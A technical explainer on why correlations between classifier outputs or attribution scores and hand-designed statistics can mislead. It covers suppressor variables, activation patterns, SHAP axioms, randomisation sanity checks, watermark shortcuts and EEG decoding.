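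Word length is unrelated to the class, but a detector that computes $f = x_1 - x_2$ uses it to subtract the part of sentence length that comes from legal writing, and so recovers $y$ perfectly. A variable that helps in this way is called a suppressor. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) uses the same equations for brain recordings, with a heartbeat as a possible source of $d$.

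If $d$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the covariance of word length with the output has an own part of $-\sigma^2$ and a borrowed part of $+\sigma^2$, which cancel, so the correlation is zero. Even sentence length has a correlation with the output of only $1/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$, which is 0.45 for $\sigma = 2$ and falls as the noise grows. The interventional SHAP score of word length is $-x_2$, so it has a correlation of −1 with word length, and for $\sigma = 2$ its standard deviation is twice that of the output. In this case the attributions show that the classifier depends on word length, while the output correlation does not.

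This does not require an unusual coincidence. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* gives the least-squares weight of the second of two standardised predictors as

$$\beta_2 = \frac{r_{y2} - r_{y1}\, r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}^2},$$

where $r_{y1}$ and $r_{y2}$ are the predictors' correlations with the target and $r_{12}$ is their correlation with each other. If the second predictor is unrelated to the target, $r_{y2} = 0$, but the weight is still not zero as long as the first predictor is informative and the two correlate. The best linear rule then needs the suppressor.

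A classifier can give a large weight to a feature that is uncorrelated with its output. In another example, Haufe and colleagues simulated two channels of brain data, of which only the first differed between the classes. The channels' correlations with the class were 0.83 and 0.04. The best linear classifier's output had a correlation of 0.92 with the class, and the classifier gave the second channel twice the weight of the first. The second weight is larger partly because of units, since the second channel varies much less. A change of one standard deviation in the second channel moves the output by 0.77, compared with 1.81 for the first. The second channel's effect is still sizeable, even though its exact correlation with the output is zero.

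### Weights and activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues distinguish the weights of a linear classifier, which they call an extraction filter, from its *activation pattern*. The filter specifies how to combine the channels to obtain the output. The pattern specifies how strongly the output's signal appears in each channel. For a single output, the pattern is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma w}{w^\top \Sigma w},$$

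so each entry is the covariance of a channel with the output, divided by the output's variance. Multiplying the entry by the standard deviation of the output and dividing by that of the channel gives $r(s_j, f)$. The output–statistic profile of a linear classifier is therefore its activation pattern in other units. It is proportional to the weights only if the statistics are uncorrelated (and on the same scale).

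The pattern and the weights serve different purposes. A surgeon who wants to locate a brain function needs the pattern, and might cut in the wrong place by following the weights. Someone building a device that decodes a paralysed patient's intentions needs good weights, even if they don't resemble the anatomy.

In a simulation with 64 channels, the same researchers compared the true pattern of the class signal with estimates from 100 data sets. The recovered patterns correlated with the truth at 0.96 to 0.99. Logistic regression weights correlated with it at only 0.44 to 0.76, depending on how strongly training penalised large weights, and varied much more between data sets. Plain covariance between channel and class label did as well as the patterns. When the researchers used correlation with the label instead, the match with the truth was 0.87, because correlation divides by each channel's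 standard deviation and so gives a lower score to a channel that carries the signal with a lot of noise.

Regression analysts use a similar pair of numbers, a predictor's weight and its *structure coefficient*. The structure coefficient is the correlation of the predictor with the model's predictions, which is the same as $r(s_j, f)$. *Investigating bias in squared regression structure coefficients* repeats earlier advice to interpret weights together with structure coefficients or plain correlations. A low weight with a high structure coefficient suggests redundancy, as for the commas, while a high weight with a low structure coefficient suggests suppression, as for word length. With a network that takes tokens as input, the analyst has only the correlation and cannot make this comparison.

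That plain covariance with the label did so well raises a further problem. For a model fitted by least squares, as the same neuroimaging paper notes, one can replace the output by the class label when computing the pattern and get the same result. The reason extends beyond linear models. Suppose a detector's output is the true probability that a text is machine-written, given everything in the text, and let $y$ now be 1 for machine texts and 0 for human ones. The error $y - f$ then averages zero for every possible text, so it is uncorrelated with every statistic that anyone could compute from the text. It follows that $\mathrm{Cov}(s, f) = \mathrm{Cov}(s, y)$, and

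$$r(s, f) = \frac{r(s, y)}{r(f, y)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every statistic, so an analyst could compute the whole profile, up to one constant factor, from the labelled texts without running the detector. The closer a detector comes to this ideal, the more its output profile reflects which statistics are informative rather than how the detector works. Real detectors fall short, especially on unfamiliar texts, so it is worth comparing the output profile with one computed from the true labels.

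### Curves and interactions

So far, we have assumed that the classifier's output is a weighted sum. If it isn't, a statistic the classifier uses can have zero correlation with both the output and its own attribution score.

A U-shaped dependence is one such case. Let $f = s^2$, where $s$ is symmetric around zero, as for a detector that reacts to unusually short or long sentences. The SHAP score is $s^2$ minus its average, so both the score and the output have zero correlation with $s$. If $s$ is normally distributed, its distance from the mean, $|s|$, would correlate with the output at 0.94, but only an analyst who suspected a U-shape would have included $|s|$ in the list of statistics.

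A product behaves similarly. Let $f = s_1 s_3$, where the two statistics are independent and have mean 0 and variance 1. Neither statistic correlates with the output. Both SHAP scores equal half the product, so neither score correlates with its own statistic. Splitting the texts by the sign of $s_3$ reveals the dependence. If the statistics are normally distributed, $s_1$ correlates with the output at 0.80 where $s_3$ is positive and at −0.80 where it is negative. The correlation also depends on the collection of texts. If the mean of $s_3$ were 1 instead of 0, $s_1$ would correlate at 0.71 with the output of the same detector.

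The artificial function in *φ-Table* included a symmetric curve, an interacting pair, and a proxy that merely correlated with another feature. All three can rank high without a clear direction, so the lack of a clear direction does not by itself show which of them is present.

Suppression and interaction can also occur together. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, take independent signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ and noise $d$, all normally distributed with mean zero, and define three inputs:

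$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d.$$

The class is the sign of $s_1 s_2$. The best classifier needs $x_3$ because it computes $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, which removes the noise from both factors. But its output equals $s_1 s_2$, which is independent of $x_3$. The gradient with respect to $x_3$ is $s_1 - s_2$ and the interventional SHAP score is $\tfrac{1}{2} d (s_1 - s_2)$, and neither correlates with $x_3$. Correlating $x_3$ with the output, gradient or SHAP score therefore doesn't show that the classifier uses it. The size of the scores does show it, since the gradient and a SHAP approximation both gave $x_3$ substantial importance on 2,500 simulated inputs.

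### The dispute over what importance means

Gjølbye and colleagues consider that substantial importance a false positive and propose a method that reduces it to almost zero, but it is a true positive by the definition of use in this article's first section. Researchers have argued over this for more than a decade, and the disagreement is largely about what an explanation is for.

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) propose that an attribution method should give a feature non-zero importance only if the feature is statistically associated with the true class. They call this requirement the *statistical association property*. They argue that people assume this association when they use explanations to check a model, discover something about the world or choose an intervention. In their example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age.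 Baseline blood pressure depends on age, so a good model corrects for age. A doctor who sees age highlighted may conclude that age matters for the disease, or may reject a sound model for relying on something irrelevant. Likewise, a hiring model can put weight on a protected attribute to remove its influence from another feature.

Popular methods fail this requirement. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived the scores that attribution methods give a suppressor in a two-feature problem. Gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP give it a non-zero score, as does measuring how much accuracy drops when its values are shuffled. Activation patterns and methods based on the average output at each value of the feature give it a score of zero.

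Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, ran the corresponding test on synthetic 8 by 8 pixel images. The class signal was in the two left corners and a distractor was in the two upper corners. Several methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation and SHAP, assigned importance to the upper right corner, which contained no information about the class. Activation patterns scored almost perfectly, but the benchmark counts a pixel as important if it is associated with the class, which by design favors methods that measure covariance. The experiment is good evidence that relevance scores do not locate class information. It is not evidence that they misdescribe the classifier, because the classifiers did use the upper right corner to cancel the distractor.

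Others start from the classifier and require a score of zero for any feature it does not depend on, which is known as the Dummy axiom. Interventional SHAP satisfies this axiom, but conditional SHAP does not. Chen and colleagues tested what difference this makes with a model that predicted whether borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by each kind of score, then set the features to their average values one at a time, starting from the top. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, because the conditional ranking places some features near the top that have little or no effect on the model's output.

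Chen and colleagues also constructed a case that favours conditional scores. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Ranking by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes, because these scores also gave credit to genes that the model did not pick. They conclude that the choice depends on whether one wants to explain the model or the data, and that most applications call for explaining the model. Sarpong and Commey similarly say that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

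The positions are closer than they look. Haufe and colleagues (2026) grant that a developer may want a list of all the features a model uses, for example to remove the rest. The image benchmark paper suggests taking the features that are both associated with the class and highlighted by a conventional method. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, concede that testing features one at a time is not enough. If the class is the product of two independent features that are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, neither feature alone is associated with the class, but together they determine it.

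Martin and Haufe also show how easy it is to misread a correct score. In their example, a patient's blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates eaten at breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. A reading of 125 suggests diabetes in a patient who ate nothing, but a breakfast with 100 units of carbohydrate would fully explain the same reading without diabetes. SHAP therefore counts carbohydrates as evidence against diabetes. This correctly describes the prediction, but it would be absurd to conclude that a large breakfast protects against the disease.

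The model-centred definition is appropriate for finding out which features a classifier uses. Under this definition, a suppressor counts as used even though it is uninformative. An attribution score alone does not show what the classifier uses a feature for. For example, Clark and colleagues point out that the score cannot distinguish a watermark used as a shortcut from one used to cancel noise.

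One objection does affect the definition. Haufe and colleagues observe that in the subtraction example, changing the suppressor at its source leaves the output unchanged. Making a text more legal lengthens both its words and its sentences, so $x_1 - x_2$ stays the same. The output changes only if the words get longer while the sentences stay as they were. Word length changes in both cases, so the claim that the detector uses word length is incomplete without specifying what stays fixed.

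### Statistics that no test can tell apart

In some pairs of statistics, neither can be changed while the other is held fixed. For example, mean sentence length $\bar{L}$ and the number of sentences per word, $1/\bar{L}$, determine each other, so no edit to a text can change only one of them. Any detector that computes its output from one can equally well be described as computing it from the other.

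Mean sentence length and sentences per word carry the same information, but their correlations with a detector's output can differ in strength. Take three texts with mean sentence lengths $\bar{L}$ of 10, 20 and 40 words, and a detector whose output is $1/\bar{L}$. Pearson's coefficient is 1 for sentences per word and −0.93 for sentence length. The difference in magnitude arises only because the relationship between the two statistics is nonlinear, so it isn't evidence that the detector uses one and not the other. Spearman's coefficients, which depend only on rank, are 1 and −1, equal in magnitude.

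The same can happen with more than two statistics. Since $\bar{L} = N/N_s$, the number of words $N$, the number of sentences $N_s$ and mean sentence length satisfy

$$\log N - \log N_s - \log \bar{L} = 0$$

for every text. A detector with output $\log \bar{L}$ has a weight of 1 on log sentence length and 0 on the other two logarithms. It also has weights of 0, 1 and −1 on log sentence length, log words and log sentences, because the outputs are identical. Nobody can change sentence length with both counts fixed, so whether the detector uses sentence length "itself" has no answer until the analyst removes one of the three from the list.

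Other pairs of statistics coincide only in a particular collection of texts. If every sentence ends in a full stop and full stops occur nowhere else, the number of full stops per hundred words is exactly $100/\bar{L}$, and no analysis of those texts can separate it from sentence length. Replacing some full stops with question marks can separate the two, because it changes the count and leaves sentence length as it was.

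## How much of the correlation comes from the attribution method?

Every attribution method computes its scores from the input as well as the classifier. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation also multiply by the input value or by its distance from a baseline. Their scores can therefore correlate with a property of the input even if the classifier has learned nothing.

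### A correlation of 0.62 from random weights

Suppose the weights and input values of a linear model $f = \sum_j w_j x_j$ are all drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Gradient times input gives position $j$ the score $\phi_j = w_j x_j$. An analyst then correlates the absolute score $|w_j|\,|x_j|$ with the absolute input value $|x_j|$ across the positions of one long input.

Write $m = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ for the mean absolute value of such a random number. Its mean square is 1, so $|x_j|$ has variance $1 - m^2$. Because the weights are independent of the inputs,

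$$\mathrm{Cov}(|\phi_j|, |x_j|) = m(1 - m^2), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(|\phi_j|) = 1 - m^4 = (1 - m^2)(1 + m^2),$$

and therefore

$$r = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + m^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi + 2}} \approx 0.62.$$

The correlation arises only because $|x_j|$ appears in both of the quantities being correlated. If the analyst keeps the signs, the correlation is zero, since positive and negative weights are equally common. The plain gradient is $w_j$, so it doesn't correlate with the input either. The problem is worse across inputs, where the total absolute score of an input correlates with its total absolute value at about 0.80 when there are many positions.

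The absolute scores of two untrained models for the same input also correlate, at 0.39, the square of 0.62. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, found a similar correlation with images of handwritten digits. They multiplied each image separately by two random lists, left out the black pixels, and got an average rank correlation of 0.424 between the two results.

This effect is especially likely to influence correlations across positions. Allouche and colleagues found that relevance correlates with the energy of the first vowel resonance, but this may be partly because relevance propagation multiplies by the energy at each pixel. Repeating the analysis on an untrained copy of their network would show how much of the correlation comes from this multiplication.

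Leaving out the multiplier does not always remove the input's influence. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) analyses a network with a single 3 by 3 filter. The network applies the filter at every pixel, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter placements covering it gave a positive result. This pattern is the same throughout an evenly coloured area, so the gradient is constant there and changes only near edges. Even with random weights, a gradient map therefore outlines objects and can correlate with any statistic that measures contrast or detail.

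The multiplier seems to distort attributions less for text than for images. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) replaced trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and computed integrated gradients with and without the multiplier. In an image network, the maps with the multiplier kept much of the picture's structure throughout, while those without it looked random from the third layer on. In a sentence-sentiment classifier, both versions changed immediately, and their median similarity to the original scores was close to zero. Adding up the scores for the many numbers in a token's vector cancels most of the multiplier's effect. This is reassuring for signed token scores in our detector of machine-written text, but not for absolute ones.

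### The watermark experiment

The input can dominate attribution scores even in trained networks. Clark and colleagues showed this in February 2026 with networks that told cats from dogs, using 4,800 images of each. In the confounded version of the data, 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images carried a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped predict the class. In the balanced version, half the images of each class carried it, and in the third version none did. The researchers trained 25 networks on each version, using five data splits and five random starts.

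Accuracy here is the probability that a network rates a random dog image as more dog-like than a random cat image. Networks trained on confounded data reached 0.92 on images with the same confound but only 0.79 on balanced images, where the watermark led to errors. Networks trained on balanced data scored 0.89 on all three versions of the test data. The networks trained on confounded data therefore used the watermark to tell the classes apart.

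The researchers took every test image with and without the watermark and divided each network's mean absolute attribution score in the watermark's area by its mean over the whole image. The ratio was around 1 without the watermark and around 2 with it, whichever version the network had trained on. The table shows what percentage of the variance in this ratio each factor accounts for.

| Source of the scores | Watermark present or absent in test image | Training: confounded or balanced | Training: balanced or no watermarks |
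|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45 | 2 | 33 |
| Integrated gradients | 64 | 2 | 13 |
| Gradient SHAP | 63 | 2 | 13 |
| Relevance propagation, $\epsilon$ variant | 67 | 3 | 10 |
| Relevance propagation, $\alpha\beta$ variant | 54 | 3 | 17 |
| Edge filter | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Raw pixel values | 51 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows involve no network. The edge filter compares each pixel with its neighbours, and its maps looked much like those of the attribution methods. The watermark's score was almost the same whether or not it was informative in training. However, the right-hand column shows that its score was highest for networks trained without watermarks. That difference would mislead an analyst looking for learned shortcuts.

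Reversing the colour coding suggests how much the results depend on the raw input values. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1 as the darkest value instead of the brightest. The images contained the same information and the networks were equally accurate, but the watermark now lowered the ratio for gradient SHAP and the $\epsilon$ variant of relevance propagation. It also lowered the ratio for integrated gradients, except in networks trained without watermarks. Deconvolution and the $\alpha\beta$ variant still gave the watermark a raised score, as did the edge filter, which is unaffected by the reversal.

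The same team also changed the brightness of whole images of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in brighter images, regardless of training. The fifth, deconvolution, responded to the change only in networks for which lightness had been informative.

These results undermine some readings of attribution scores more than others. A balanced network may need the watermark to cancel its effect on the pixels underneath, as with a suppressor. Networks trained without watermarks also depended on it somewhat, since their accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images had one. A high score for the watermark in these networks may therefore correctly reflect its effect on the output. But the confounded networks relied on the watermark to separate the classes, and their scores barely differed from those of the other networks. The analysis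 used absolute values, so it could not show whether the watermark counted consistently towards "dog", which might have distinguished the confounded networks from the others. It also covered only one standard type of image network, with the attribution methods at their default settings.

Attribution scores sometimes respond to what a network has learned about a watermark. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) varied the share of watermarked images used to train networks that told horses from zebras, then ranked 12 kinds of image segment by relevance. At a share of 25%, the watermark's average rank was already about 2.3, although removing the watermark changed accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points. At higher shares, the rank reached 1.5 and the change in accuracy grew to 50 points. Relevance therefore revealed the shortcut even when the networks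 depended on it only slightly, but it hardly showed how much they depended on it.

### Scores that follow the number of neighbours

In a network that processes graphs, attribution scores can follow the structure of the graph. A graph consists of nodes joined by links, and a node's *degree* is its number of links. Graph networks commonly update each node by adding in the values of its neighbours. Take one linear layer with weight $a$ for a node's own value and $b$ for each neighbour's, and average the results over all $n$ nodes. Then

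$$f = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \Big( a x_i + b \sum_{k \in N(i)} x_k \Big), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = \frac{a + b \deg(j)}{n},$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of node $i$. For almost any weights, trained or random, a node with 100 links has a much larger gradient than a node with two. This score is correct, because the output really does respond more to well-connected nodes. But the pattern comes from the way the network adds up values, and it would be there without any training.

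Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature*, measured how closely explanations followed degree in a larger network of this type. The network had three layers, linked genes whose proteins interact, and used gene activity to classify tissue samples as breast cancer or normal. They gave each gene a hub score, which compares the average absolute attribution one and two links away from the gene with the average farther out. They then fitted a straight line predicting the hub score from the logarithm of degree.

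Hub scores from integrated gradients rose with degree, which accounted for 19.6% of their variance ($R^2 = 0.196$). Scores from GNNExplainer, which searches for a small part of the graph sufficient to preserve the prediction, fell with degree, which accounted for 8.5% of their variance. Scores from plain gradients and relevance propagation showed almost no linear dependence on degree, which accounted for less than 0.1% of the variance for each method.

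The straight-line fit misses much of the association. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation between hub score and degree was 0.72. The team also combined several methods into a consensus score. Its rank correlation with degree was 0.69, or 0.79 after they tuned the weights of the methods, so its ranking of the genes followed degree about as closely as that of integrated gradients. The consensus score's $R^2$ was only 0.023, however, and the team concluded that combining the methods had greatly reduced the bias towards well-connected genes.

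To remove the effect of degree, Higgins and colleagues subtracted the fitted line and ranked the roughly 11,000 genes again. With integrated gradients, the cancer gene BRCA1 dropped from place 900 to 2,037 and TP53 from 79 to 194, while ESR1 only moved from 20 to 27. With GNNExplainer, which had given well-connected genes lower scores, TP53 rose from 8,611 to 1,865. The four cancer genes they examined hardly moved in the tuned consensus ranking, which they take as a sign that it captures more than degree. This is weak evidence, because subtracting a line that accounts for 2% of the variance can leave most of the rank correlation with degree in place. They call for comparisons with genes of matching degree before drawing conclusions about mechanisms.

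### The randomisation checks of 2018

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two general tests for such effects in 2018. One replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the attribution maps before and after. The other trains a second network on shuffled labels and compares its maps with the original network's. The networks trained on shuffled labels memorised more than 95% of them but did no better than chance on new images. If a method's maps stay the same in either test, they cannot reflect what the network learned about the classes.

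Randomizing the network's weights barely changed the scores from guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that drops negative values during the backward pass. It changed plain gradients a great deal. For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the size of the change depended on how it was measured. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the rank correlation of absolute scores stayed high, but the correlation of signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

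Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, had already replied to an earlier version of the work, tracing the similarity to black pixels and the use of absolute values. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero in any network, and nearly 80% of a typical digit image is black. Two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if the same half of their positions is set to zero. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation of absolute scores dropped to about 0.4, roughly what the multiplier produces by itself.

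Another objection concerns the choice of task. In a picture of a single digit on a black background, an attribution method may highlight the digit whether the network is random or trained, and for the trained network this would be correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore built tasks in which only part of the picture mattered. In one, each input showed two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from a particular group of classes. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the 2018 test, passed this one because it highlighted both photographs for an untrained network but only the relevant one for the trained network.

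Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to using the randomisation test to rank attribution methods. A map of pure noise changes completely when the weights change, so it scores very well. Randomising only the top layers also leaves the lower ones unchanged, so parts of the image that activated them strongly tend to stay influential. The team also replaced the highest-scoring regions of images with blurred copies and measured how far the output fell. Guided backpropagation and several variants of relevance propagation did better than gradients or integrated gradients, the reverse of their order under randomisation. Some of the researchers had helped to develop relevance propagation, but the argument about noise does not depend on that. The team accepts the randomisation test as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights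 affect the map at all.

Sarpong and Commey likewise call the checks necessary but not sufficient. Recent results also show how much the similarity measure matters. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one method's maps before and after full randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which would suggest a clear failure, but their top 10% of image patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. Some new methods do seem insensitive to part of the network. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), a variant of relevance propagation kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 after the last three layers received random weights.

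### Planted features

Randomisation can show that a score depends on the network, but not that it identifies the right feature. Testing that requires a network known to use a particular feature. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) created such networks in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They assigned labels to bird photographs at random, so that nothing in the original pictures could predict them, and then altered the pictures in one class, for instance by adding a watermark or blurring an area. A network that classified new pictures with high accuracy had to be using the alteration.

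Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. For these networks, nearly all of the absolute attribution should fall in the area that the alteration affects, even in unaltered pictures, where the alteration's absence is the evidence. No method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing on average 69% of the attribution in an area that covered 40% of the picture. It often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. The share of attribution in the altered area should also have risen with accuracy during training, but the trend was weak or noisy for most combinations of method and alteration.

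Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on beer reviews. They again assigned the labels at random, then changed every article to "the" in one class and to "a" in the other. A network with over 97% accuracy had to be using the articles. They then examined the network's attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to its summary of the text. Some researchers treat these weights as attribution scores. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the total weight. Correlating these weights with hand-designed statistics would have missed almost the only thing the network used.

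Some methods do better on simpler problems. Higgins and colleagues planted signals in small artificial graphs, including one where five of the 12 nodes carried the signal. Integrated gradients put 73% of its absolute attribution on those five nodes, and relevance propagation put 72% there. Plain gradients put 46% there and GNNExplainer 50%, not far above the 42% that an even spread would give.

There is also a practical defence of explanation methods. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared ways of correcting image networks that had learned shortcuts, and found that those based on explanations generally beat the others. But the most consistent of them generates altered images that change the network's answer and doesn't use attribution scores. Clustering attribution maps to find the affected groups of images worked poorly when features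 were complex or one group was very small.

### Baselines to report with a correlation profile

Suppose that in our detector, the absolute scores in the first sentence of a text correlate at 0.5 with mean sentence length. The analyst can compute the same correlation for 20 untrained networks of the same design, each with different random weights. If these give values between 0.45 and 0.55, the detector's 0.5 is no evidence that it has learned anything about sentence length. If they give values around 0.1, training has produced most of the correlation. All layers need random weights, because trained lower layers can preserve part of the pattern.

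The detector may still use sentence length if its correlation matches that of the untrained networks, but the correlation alone can't show whether it does. As in the digit example, something that an untrained network also highlights may be useful for the trained network's task.

Untrained networks differ from trained ones in many ways, such as the size of their weights. A network trained on the same texts with the labels "human" and "machine" shuffled is a closer comparison, because it has also been trained but cannot have learned which statistics distinguish the classes. If a correlation appears in the real detector but not in this one, it must come from either the true labels or variation between training runs. Training several networks of each kind helps separate the two.

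If we suspect that the classifier uses a particular attribute, we can make an even more specific comparison. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) ranks image regions by attribution in three networks: the one under test, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected attribute. It then correlates the rankings. In our case, we would train the balanced network on human and machine texts with the same distribution of sentence lengths.

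A model-free baseline replaces the attribution scores with numbers that depend only on the input. For images, these could be the raw pixel values or the output of an edge filter. For text, they could be each word's rarity or the length of its token vector, combined over the same regions as the attribution scores. If the resulting profile looks like the detector's, the attribution scores add little to what the texts alone would have shown. This baseline is the easiest to compute, and it would have been enough to raise doubts in the watermark experiment.

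A second attribution method helps most if its formula differs in the relevant way, for example by having no input multiplier. Higgins and colleagues applied several methods to the same cancer network and looked up the functions of the 100 genes with the highest hub scores. With integrated gradients, these genes were mostly involved in making proteins, with plain gradients in signalling between nerve cells, and with relevance propagation in breaking down foreign substances. A researcher who saw only one of these lists could have drawn a confident conclusion about what the network had learned. Agreement between methods is less conclusive than disagreement, since all five methods in the watermark experiment highlighted the watermark regardless of its role in training.

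Zhou and colleagues recommend first testing the analysis on a network that is guaranteed to use a known feature. For our detector, the analyst could label texts at random, merge short sentences into longer ones in the texts labelled "machine", and train a network on the result. If sentence length, or something that changed with it, does not rank near the top of that network's profile, a low correlation in the real detector's profile is very weak evidence that the detector ignores a feature.

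## What have such correlations shown for brain signals, sound and text?

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. Neuroscientists already know which statistic to look for in these recordings: *band power*, which measures how strongly the voltages oscillate within a range of frequencies. When a person moves a hand, power in the alpha band (7–13 Hz) falls over the brain's motor areas, more so on the side opposite the hand, while power in the gamma band (here 71–91 Hz) rises.

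Schirrmeister, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for brain mapping and decoding*, trained a separate network for each of 20 volunteers to tell from a few seconds of raw EEG voltages whether the person was moving the left hand, the right hand or both feet, or resting. Each volunteer completed about 1,000 trials. Their main network was right on 92.5% of new trials, compared with 91.2% for a standard method that computes band power by design. The team then drew two kinds of scalp map to check whether the network computes band power too, since similar accuracy does not show that it does.

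### Two maps of one network

The *activity map* shows unit–statistic correlations. The researchers computed it as follows.

1. They filtered each electrode's signal to one frequency band and traced its envelope, the curve that follows the height of the waves.
2. They averaged the squared envelope over each stretch of signal that a hidden unit receives.
3. They recorded the unit's output for the same stretch.
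4. They correlated the two for every band, electrode and filter. (A filter is a set of hidden units that apply the same weights at different times.)
5. They averaged the absolute correlations over all filters in a layer, so that positive and negative ones could not cancel.
6. They subtracted the same average for an untrained network, then averaged over volunteers.

The *perturbation map* starts from changes that the researchers made themselves.

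1. They used a Fourier transform to split each training trial into waves of different frequencies. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its height, and a phase, which is the timing of its peaks.
2. They added random noise to every amplitude and left the phases alone.
3. They turned the result back into an ordinary signal and ran the network on it.
4. They recorded how much the output for each class had changed.
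5. They repeated this with 400 sets of noise and correlated the change in each amplitude with the change in each output.

This is an output–statistic correlation, but between changes instead of between recorded values, which removes the main weakness of the ordinary kind. In unaltered recordings, amplitudes at neighbouring electrodes and frequencies rise and fall together, so an unused amplitude can correlate with the output through a used one. The added changes $p_1, p_2, \dots$ are independent of each other and have equal variance. If raising amplitude $k$ by one unit raises the output by $g_k$, then for small changes $\Delta f = \sum_k g_k p_k$, and

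$$r(p_j, \Delta f) = \frac{g_j}{\sqrt{\sum_k g_k^2}}.$$

The correlation is zero exactly when $g_j$ is zero. Suppose two amplitudes correlate at 0.9 in the recordings and the output equals one of them. The output then correlates at 1 with that amplitude and at 0.9 with the other, but its changes correlate at 1 and 0 with the noise added to each.

The squares of these correlations add up to 1 over all the perturbed amplitudes, so each correlation is small when there are many amplitudes. If 10,000 amplitudes mattered equally, each would have a correlation of 0.01 with the change in output. The values in a perturbation map are therefore meaningful relative to each other, and a low value does not by itself mean a weak effect.

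In a real network, $g_k$ differs between trials, and the map reflects its average. This averaging helps to distinguish a response to band power from a response to the exact shape of the signal. If a network responded to the voltage at one moment, a larger wave would raise its output when the wave peaked at that moment and lower it when the wave was in a trough. These effects would cancel over trials with varied timing. A clear correlation therefore suggests that the network responds to the strength of the wave regardless of its timing, at least for waves that do not start at the same point in every trial.

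### What the two maps showed

The researchers also drew a *class map*, which shows the correlation between band power and the true class without using a network. For example, it shows how alpha power at an electrode correlates with whether the trial was a right-hand trial. They used the map to confirm that band power was informative in these recordings and had the expected pattern over the scalp, and as a reference for the activity maps.

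The activity maps resembled the class map more closely with each layer, and the correlation between the units' outputs and the true class rose almost linearly with depth. The activity maps would come to resemble the class map in any accurate classifier, so the resemblance doesn't show that the network builds up band power step by step and bases its answer on it. Suppose that in a two-class problem a late unit correlates with the class at 0.8 and alpha power does so at 0.4. Even if the unit and alpha power are unrelated within each class, they correlate with each other at 0.32. A network that recognised hand movements from muscle activity in the signal would also produce such a correlation.

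Schirrmeister and colleagues raised this possibility themselves, so they measured the correlation with the class at every layer. Subtracting the untrained network's correlations does not remove the problem, because its units barely correlate with the class. Computing the activity map within each class would have helped, but they pooled all trials.

Only the perturbation map gives evidence about which features the network used. Raising amplitudes between 20 and 30 Hz raised the output for "rest" and lowered it for the three movements. The effects, averaged over classes and electrodes, peaked in the alpha, beta (13–31 Hz) and gamma bands. More gamma activity over the motor area on the side of the brain opposite a hand raised the output for that hand. Accuracy on perturbed trials stayed above 99.5% of its original value, so the noise was mild enough to leave the recordings realistic. These effects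 are good evidence that the network used band power, though only for small changes around real recordings.

The perturbation map and the class map can differ even when both are correct. Increasing alpha activity on the right side of the scalp raised the network's output for the right hand, but the researchers warn that alpha power there is not necessarily higher when people move their right hand. The network may be using the right side to cancel noise that both sides share, which would make the right side a suppressor.

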